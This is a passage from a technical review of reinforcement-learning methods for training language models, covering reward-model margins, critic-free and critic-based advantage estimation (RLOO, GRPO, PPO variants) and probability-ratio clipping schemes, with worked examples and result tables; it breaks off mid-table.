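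IPO has weaknesses of its own. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that its fixed target can leave a pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, a policy with zero loss still favours the rejected response if π_ref makes that response more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the preferred one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss controls only the gap between two responses, so both probabilities could still drift far from π_ref. The solution also depends on the opponent, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how the choice of sampling policy affects the solution.

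### Is the right order enough?

In 2024, Hao Sun and colleagues defended reward models by arguing that the models only need to rank responses correctly. This is enough for best-of-n sampling, because any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the same response on top. The Bradley-Terry probabilities could all be wrong without changing which response is selected.

An optimiser with a KL penalty uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, as well as their order. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have true scores of 1.39, 0 and −1.39, and the reference policy generates them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The table gives the optimal policies at β = 1 for three reward models that all rank the answers correctly.

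| Reward model's scores | A | B | C | True expected score | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39, 0, −1.39 | 0.582 | 0.364 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0, −5 | 0.306 | 0.692 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 5, 0, −0.1 | 0.975 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 1.34 | 1.46 |

Subtracting the divergence from the true score gives 0.32, 0.08 and −0.12. Adjusting β can correct the overall scale of the scores, but not their relative spacing. PPO is also sensitive to this spacing, because its advantages are differences in reward. Pooling raters' preferences weakens the defence further, since raters who disagree may have no single correct order.

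Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence of the difference in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Each of their labels marks which of two preferences is stronger, and a modified DPO loss pushes the gap for the stronger preference above the gap for the weaker one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on preferences derived from language models' ratings. One way of choosing which preferences to pair gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Pairing preferences at random gave lower accuracy, but the predicted gaps matched the rated gaps better and the policy wrote better responses.

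### Margins, score distributions and reasoning

Adding a margin m changes the reward-model loss to −log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) − m ), so the preferred response needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. The fitted gap then no longer equals the log-odds of the preference. For an 80% preference, a margin of 1 on every label widens the gap from 1.39 to 2.15.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to judge role-playing, using margins that need no extra labels. The margin m is the reward model's own next-token loss on the rejected response minus its loss on the preferred one. The model ranked responses 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model, but the margin may not explain the whole gain, because ChARM also adds training pairs that the model itself selects.

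Another approach predicts a distribution over a fixed set of ratings for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* computes the probability that the preferred response receives a strictly higher rating than the rejected one. The distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp of raters. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four, by 68.3% to 63.9% and 66.7% to 66.1%.

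Discrete ratings can also tie. If two responses are each equally likely to be rated 3 or 5, they tie half the time, and each is strictly higher only a quarter of the time. The categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues counts a tie as half a win for each response, so each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If ties get no credit, the model can lower its loss by separating responses even if they are equally good.

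Reward models can also reason in writing before they judge. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, found that models trained for this with GRPO, which rewarded them for picking the human choice, did substantially worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Their alternative, BTPO, has the model write its thoughts about one response and then takes the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. Averaged over possible thoughts, this probability p serves as the response's Bradley-Terry strength:

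P(y_w preferred to y_l) = p_w / (p_w + p_l)

As in ordinary reward-model training, the gradient contains the factor 1 − P, which the GRPO versions lack. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| BTPO without the factor | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 81.6% |

Reasoning helped most in mathematics, where working through a solution can reveal an error. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where raters are more likely to differ in their values, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. Like the original model, BTPO gives each response a single strength, so it pools raters and cannot represent cyclic preferences.

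## From 2024: advantage estimation with and without a critic

GAE works differently for text than for robots, because a language model normally gets only one reward, at the end of a response that can be thousands of tokens long. From 2024 many developers dropped the critic and instead compared several responses to the same prompt, while others kept the critic and changed how they trained it.

### GAE with a single final reward

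With γ = 1, one final reward and no KL penalty, GAE at λ = 1 is the reward minus the critic's value:

A_t = r(x,y) − V(s_t)

For λ below 1, collecting the terms of the GAE sum gives

A_t = λ^{T−t} r(x,y) + (1 − λ) Σ_{l=1}^{T−t} λ^{l−1} V(s_{t+l}) − V(s_t)

The weights on the reward and the critic's later predictions sum to 1. The table gives the reward's weight in the first token's advantage.

| λ | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
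|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the critic has learned nothing and predicts the same value at every token, the first of 1,000 tokens gets an advantage of practically zero at λ = 0.95, whether the answer was right or wrong.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Each increase in λ raised the reward, although responses on this data were short, averaging between 16 and 104 tokens depending on the training method.

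### Comparing answers to the same prompt

At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and cheaper baselines exist. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF needs less variance reduction than robot control, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point. They recommended REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool and colleagues had published in 2019. The policy writes K responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

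A_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The other rewards do not depend on response i, so the baseline proof applies and the gradient is unbiased. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, so all its tokens share the same advantage.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. They wanted to avoid the cost of a critic, and also doubted that a score for the last token alone could train a critic to be accurate at every token. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

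A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

If a group contains each of the four tomato replies once, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Reply | Reward | RLOO | Reward minus mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, botanically | 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Yes, obviously | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, legally | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.53 |
| No, never | −2 | −4 | −3 | −1.60 |

The GRPO mean includes the response's own reward, which a baseline should not depend on. For the centred rewards, the only effect is a change of scale:

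r_i − r̄ = ((K − 1)/K) · ( r_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j )

The factor is ¾ in the table and 0.94 for a group of 16. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, conclude that the bias does little harm, since a slightly larger learning rate would cancel it. According to Lambert, the main practical differences between RLOO and GRPO are where the KL penalty goes and whether the algorithm clips the probability ratio. Clipping had no effect in the original GRPO run because Shao and colleagues, who sampled 64 responses per question, took only one gradient step on each batch, and every ratio is still 1 at that step.

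Both methods compare only answers to the same prompt, so they also remove the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves in each prompt's rewards.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO and other methods on Reddit summaries (with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model) and on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 judged each model's output against the summaries or preferred responses in the datasets, and the table gives the win rates.

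| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Critic as baseline (λ = 1), no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

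The critic at λ = 1 did no better than an average of past rewards, so token-by-token values brought no benefit in these tests. How far PPO fell behind is less informative. On the Llama dialogue task, its responses averaged 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, which suggests that this PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have fixed. Generating text takes longer with RLOO, because it needs several responses to every prompt.

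### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division in GRPO changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group has 16 responses.

| Correct responses | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 and −0.06 | 3.87 and −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1.00 and −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 and −0.94 | 0.26 and −3.87 |

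The first number in each pair is for correct responses. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages for a prompt of medium difficulty and roughly quadruples them for a very hard or very easy one. With large groups, the average gradient for a prompt with success probability p becomes ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate.

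Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that this reweighting is limited for right-or-wrong rewards. In a group of up to 16 answers with mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.24, whereas with continuous rewards it can be arbitrarily small. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 5. Reward models produce continuous scores, so this problem also arises in RLHF.

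Wei and colleagues saw the effect on Pendulum, a task in which the policy swings a pole upright. With 25-step episodes, the 95th-percentile group standard deviation was 22 times the 5th-percentile one early on and 657 times by the end. The version that divides by the group standard deviation fell behind the version that doesn't, known as Dr. GRPO. On the HalfCheetah running task, the ratio stayed around 3 and division made almost no difference.

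Neither variant learns anything from a group whose rewards are all equal. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers.

### One baseline for every token

The group mean estimates the value of the prompt, but the value changes as the response develops. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, call the mean a biased estimate for later tokens. The gradient remains unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the current token, but it is noisier than it would be with an accurate critic.

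Their remedy restores λ without a critic. They start from the older form of the GAE gradient, in which each residual updates a fading trace of earlier tokens, and replace every residual with the group advantage. Since that advantage is the same throughout a response, the token at position t has its advantage multiplied by 1 + λ + … + λ^{T−t}, ignoring clipping. At λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1 for the last token and approaches 100 for tokens far from the end. The method cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, but it beat GRPO by more than 3 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

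### Separate λ values and longer memories

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to two faults in the usual set-up. First, the critic's initial value estimates are inaccurate, often because it is a copy of a reward model that has only learned to score finished answers. Second, the signal from the final reward decays before it reaches early tokens. Their method, VC-PPO, addresses the first fault by training the critic on the initial policy's responses before reinforcement learning begins, and the second by using separate values of λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets.

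The usual critic target is A_t + V(s_t). With λ = 0.95 and a long response, the critic is trained mostly on its own predictions for nearby tokens. With λ = 1, the target at every token is the observed reward. The policy update can still use a smaller λ to reduce noise. VC-PPO, which sets λ separately for the critic and the policy, significantly outperformed ordinary PPO on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

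A fixed λ for the policy still treats short and long responses differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made it depend on the length L of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The reward's weight at the first token is then about e^{−1/α}, whatever the length. With α = 0.5, this weight is about 0.14. The corresponding λ is 0.998 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000. The formula only works when αL is greater than 1.

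It also has a small theoretical drawback. The final length is unknown when the policy chooses a token, and it may be related to whether the answer succeeds. If it is, later residuals no longer average to zero after weighting, so even an exact critic does not guarantee an unbiased gradient when λ is below 1. VAPO combines this formula with value pretraining, group sampling and other techniques, so its overall results do not show how much adapting λ helps on its own.

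Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ slightly, from 1 to 0.999888, gave significantly higher reward on a set of reasoning puzzles with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They chose this value so that 40% of the final reward signal would reach the first token of the longest possible response. Many earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 only against values such as 0.95, at which the reward has almost no influence on early tokens of a long response.

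### Bounded values and raw advantages

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the remaining causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound algorithm should have reached almost 100%. Ordinary PPO collapsed. Training became stable at λ = 1 when they replaced PPO's clipping with DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, so they could use that setting to test improvements to the critic.

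One fault was that the critic predicted impossible values. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, so must every expected reward, but the usual linear output can give any number. Qi and colleagues passed the output z through a bounded curve (π here is the number 3.14…):

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) ( ½ + arctan(z)/π )

Bounding the values removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward approached 1. Setting λ = 1 for the critic's targets then made training steadier and faster. It also corrected the critic's explained variance, which had been misleadingly close to 1 with λ = 0.99 only because the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions.

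Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Qi and colleagues consider this a mistake. Advantages should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, so that updates get smaller, but the division scales them back up and amplifies noise. Subtracting the mean can also reverse signs. Advantages of 0.01 and 0.03 become −1 and 1, so training would discourage a token that had done slightly better than expected. When they kept the raw advantages, training reward was comparable and accuracy on held-out competition problems was higher.

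The full recipe, BPCO, combines these changes with a length-adaptive λ. In larger tests, BPCO sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses for each method. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. When another model scored answers against written criteria, BPCO learned faster but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. These comparisons exclude the critic's computation and memory. On the larger problem set, removing the advantage normalisation helped only modestly.

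### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues give it an extra input z, such as the reference answer:

A_t = r(x,y) − V(s_t, z)

This adds no bias if z is independent of the current token, given the text so far. The critic's average contribution to the gradient then splits into a product:

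E[ V(s_t, z) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) | s_t ] = E[ V(s_t, z) | s_t ] · E[ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) | s_t ] = 0

The last factor is zero by the baseline proof. A fixed reference answer meets the condition, as do the other responses in the group and their rewards. The response's own later tokens, its reward and any feedback on it do not, because they may depend on the current token. The argument covers λ = 1, but at lower λ, errors in the critic can bias the gradient as usual.

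Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics at λ = 1 on a 4-billion-parameter model, with two or three random seeds per task. Training with these critics reached higher rewards than training with ordinary critics on every task. The largest gain came in sudoku, where the critic was given the completed grid. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed correctly. On a programming task, the critic was given only the other three responses and their rewards, and it still outperformed both the group mean and an ordinary critic.

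For cases where the critic is unreliable, they also propose a mixed baseline called TETHER:

b_t = (1 − w) · (mean reward of the other responses) + w · V(s_t)

The weight w starts at zero. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, and the next batch uses a smoothed version of that value. Fitting w on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the response's own reward. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on two of them, matched it on one and did worse on sudoku.

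A critic that predicts rewards more accurately does not always produce a better policy. In mathematics runs by Wei and colleagues, a critic with access to the answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet average benchmark accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points. Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the answer helped on their large problem set, led to earlier overfitting on the small one, and did not help when the critic was given written grading criteria.

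### Critics that reason

An ordinary critic must judge a partial solution in one pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue from complexity theory that this can be too little computation. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and theorists widely believe that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve all such problems in one pass. This result concerns the hardest cases, and judging a mathematics solution may not be one of them. Their experiment provides more direct evidence, because critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each trained with ten random seeds, had similar errors, so size alone did not help.

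GenAC instead uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving the partial solution a score from 0 to 10, rescaled to a value v between 0 and 1. The critic learns by REINFORCE with a reward of 1 − (r − v)². The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. Given eight possible next steps, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

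An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Most of its lead over VC-PPO came from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Each GenAC iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO, and the other methods did not get the same extra computation in the comparison.

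### Alignment, noise and the crossover

Studies usually tested a single batch size, whether they favoured critics or groups. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They define batch size B as the number of responses (episodes in the control tasks) per policy update.

Their analysis concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers largely ignore its length. Let g be the true policy gradient and ĝ the estimate from one response. An estimator's alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average and g, and its noise scale ν is its variance relative to the squared length of its average:

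c = cos( E[ĝ], g ), ν = Var(ĝ) / ‖E[ĝ]‖²

Averaging B responses leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by B. The batch gradient's mean squared length is therefore ‖E[ĝ]‖²(1 + ν/B), while its average component along g is c‖E[ĝ]‖. Dividing the second by the square root of the first gives an approximate expected cosine:

E[ cos(ĝ_B, g) ] ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. A critic typically lowers ν, and bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers c. If PPO has the better cosine at small batches and GRPO the better alignment, the two are equal at

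B* = ( c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO ) / ( c_GRPO² − c_PPO² )

In a hypothetical example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. The crossover is then at (640 − 100)/0.36 = 1,500 responses.

| Batch size | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If PPO relied less on its critic, with c = 0.95 and ν = 400, the crossover would move to about 5,150. Multiplying both noise scales by ten would multiply the crossover by ten.

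Policy gradient estimates can be noisier on longer tasks. Each action's ∇log π has mean zero given what came before, so the contributions of different actions are uncorrelated and their mean squared lengths add. For a single reward between 0 and 1, the variance of plain REINFORCE is therefore at most CH, where H is the number of actions and C bounds the mean squared length for one action. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 at 5 steps to 4,032 at 200.

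### The 2026 comparison

Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective to isolate the effect of the advantage estimates. The objective drops tokens whose probability ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5 instead of using PPO's usual clipping. GRPO normally used groups of 16 responses, while PPO used one response per prompt and a length-adaptive λ set by a parameter α. A smaller α makes PPO rely more on the critic.

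The control tasks gave one reward at the end of each episode. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led or PPO no longer led. The researchers counted differences of less than two standard errors as ties.

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
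| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie by the largest batch | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

PPO led at the smallest batch in every setting except the shortest Pendulum task. GRPO generally caught up later with longer episodes, and later on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum. PPO scored almost the same with λ = 1 as with α = 1.5, so on these tasks a critic could help as a baseline without bootstrapping.

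The language-model tests covered mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and tasks in which an agent ran shell commands over up to 64 turns. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
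| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Shell commands | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Shell commands | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Shell commands | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO performed worse than GRPO on large mathematics batches when bootstrapping was heavy (α = 0.1), as the alignment model predicts, but matched GRPO when bootstrapping was lighter.

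A critic saved computation only when batches were small. On the shell tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch and α = 0.5 matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. A developer training only one model would have to add those hours, but PPO would still use less than half as many as GRPO. At 2,048 responses the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation.

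The gradient measurements support the explanation only for the control tasks, where the formula predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Language-model training departs from the theory because it uses slightly outdated samples and an optimiser that rescales the gradient.

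The shell results come from one training run per setting, and their error bars reflect only repeated evaluation. Both language-model settings used small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. PPO also normalised its advantages across each batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so a better critic recipe might move the crossover. The language-model runs used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so they do not show where the crossover would lie with a reward model trained on human preferences.

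## From 2025: ratio clipping with large vocabularies and long responses

Researchers developed PPO's clip on tasks with few actions. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, most of which it gives a tiny probability, and one response may contain thousands of tokens. From 2025, several groups argued that a fixed limit on the probability ratio works badly under these conditions and proposed replacements.

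### What the clip measures

The total variation distance between the old and new policies at a given state is also an average over tokens sampled from the old one:

TV(π_old, π_θ) = ½ Σ_a π_old(a) | π_θ(a)/π_old(a) − 1 | = ½ E[ |ρ_t − 1| ]

If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and that of "No" falls from 0.40 to 0.34, the ratios are 1.10 and 0.85. The total variation distance is half the average of |ρ_t − 1|, or ½(0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.06.

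PPO compares |ρ_t − 1| with ε for the sampled token alone. As Qi and colleagues explain in their paper on the trust region, the clip therefore depends on a single random draw from the average that the theory limits. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give the variance of that draw:

Σ_a (π_θ(a) − π_old(a))² / π_old(a) − 4 TV(π_old, π_θ)²

Dividing by π_old(a) makes the variance very large when a rare token gains probability. Qi and colleagues contrast two changes:

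| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside the range at ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

If the rare token has a positive advantage, the clip removes its gradient even though its probability has changed little. The common token keeps its gradient if its advantage is negative, after a change in probability 19 times as large.

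Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues found that the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". They conclude that clipping blocks learning about important reasoning steps. But their lists do not adjust for how common each token is, and the lists also include "the" and commas.

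Qi and colleagues provide better evidence from a direct test. They removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the old policy, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned much faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's entropy high but brought little gain. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later fell as the entropy collapsed.

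### A bound for undiscounted responses

The TRPO bound becomes infinite at γ = 1, so Qi and colleagues derived one for responses of at most T tokens with a single final reward:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance at any state. L′ is the surrogate's predicted gain, E[ r(x,y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ], where the expectation is over the old policy's responses.

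The proof changes the policy one token at a time. For each token, the surrogate is calculated as if the old policy will write the rest of the response. The resulting error depends on the change at that token multiplied by the change in everything after it. The average of |ρ_t − 1| is at most 2D. The corresponding average for the remaining T − t tokens is at most 2(T − t)D, because the distance over those tokens is at most the sum of the distances at each one. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over all tokens gives 2T(T − 1)D², which is then multiplied by ξ to express the error in units of reward.

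With T = 1,000, D = 0.001 and ξ = 1, the penalty is 1.998. The predicted gain can be at most 2ξTD = 2, so the bound can guarantee an improvement of at most 0.002. It can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For a response of 10,000 tokens, the update must move less than about 0.01% of the probability at every state.

Qi and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which the penalty is 4ξ times the sum of the distances along a response, averaged over the old policy's responses. This penalty avoids the factor T², but the predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same averaged sum, or half the penalty. This bound can therefore limit a decline but cannot guarantee an improvement.

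*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives other bounds, whose errors grow in proportion to T^1.5 or T. These bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping each token separately cannot control. The proposed algorithm therefore discards every response in which any token's divergence exceeds the limit.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

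Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs differ in numerical precision and implementation details, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical, which is called training-inference mismatch. The mismatch can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

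As a result, the probability ratio may differ from 1 before the first gradient step. An error of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 2 for a token with probability 0.0001, but only 1.0002 for a token with probability 0.5. Many systems also generate new responses while training continues, so the samples come from slightly outdated weights.

The code can therefore use either of two denominators for the ratio: the probabilities the sampler used, or the ones the trainer recomputes with the same old weights. Many open-source implementations measure the trust region from the recomputed probabilities. Only the sampler's probabilities describe the behaviour policy in the theory. Using them also makes the recomputation unnecessary, which Qi and colleagues estimate cuts training compute by about 25%.

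Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch. For mixture-of-experts models, rollout routing replay records which subnetworks the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones.

### A higher limit, a shared ratio and capped weights

Qi and colleagues compare several algorithms through one formula for the gradient:

E_t[ m_t min(ρ_t, c) A_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The mask m_t is 0 for blocked tokens and 1 for the rest, and c caps the weight. PPO and GRPO use the ratio to set the mask and do not cap the weight.

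DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets the upper and lower limits separately:

clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28

The higher upper limit is meant to stop the policy from concentrating too early on tokens it already prefers. DAPO also omits the KL penalty, so it relies on clipping alone for stability, as *UP* (2026) points out. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, object that the change hardly helps rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can now rise to 1. But small differences compound, so if every batch reached the limit, the rare token would pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

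GSPO gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

ρ_seq = ( π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^{1/T}

This matches the ratio to a reward that scores the whole response. According to the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), it also greatly reduces gradient variance and instability, particularly in mixture-of-experts models.

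*Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the usual limits are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. These limits apply to the geometric mean of the token ratios, so over 1,000 tokens they let the probability of the whole response fall by 26% or rise by 49%. A single token with a ratio of 1.5 can therefore push the mean past the upper limit, and the clip then removes the gradient of every token in the response. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, since ratios of 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1.

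CISPO keeps the gradient of every token and caps only its weight. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives the objective, which for an upper cap c has the terms

sg( min(ρ_t, c) ) A_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where sg means that differentiation treats the weight as a constant. With c = 3, the rare token with a ratio of 100 has a weight of 3. PPO would remove its gradient if its advantage were positive. But CISPO has no trust region, because the mask is always 1 and the policy can keep moving in the same direction.

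### Limits that depend on the token's probability

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's one-sided mask but bases it on a divergence D_t:

m_t = 0 if (ρ_t − 1)A_t > 0 and D_t > κ, and m_t = 1 otherwise

Storing every token's probability at every position would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore uses only the sampled token:

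D_t = | π_θ(a_t | s_t) − π_old(a_t | s_t) |

This estimate never exceeds the true total variation distance, but it can miss a change elsewhere in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, where three probabilities went from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, sampling the first token gives D_t = 0, although the true distance is 0.249. A second version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens. It performed about as well as the simple one, which suggests that such missed changes did little harm in those runs.

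Yao and colleagues show that the simple rule amounts to clipping the ratio at 1 ± κ/π_old(a_t | s_t). In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same limits by calculating how far one token's ratio can move before the policy must have left a given trust region. The extreme case scales all other tokens' probabilities by a common factor, which leaves a single unknown. Defining the trust region by total variation gives DPPO's limits, while KL divergence requires a numerical solution. The policy can also leave the trust region while the token's ratio is within the limits.

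Cai and colleagues approximate the KL divergence by the quadratic ½ Σ_a π_old(a)(ρ(a) − 1)². Their method, RIPO, gives each token an equal share of this divergence, which leads to ratio limits of 1 ± √(κ/π_old). The table shows how far each method lets a token's probability move before removing the incentive to move it further.

| Method | Limits on the ratio | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.8 |
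|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 ± ε | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
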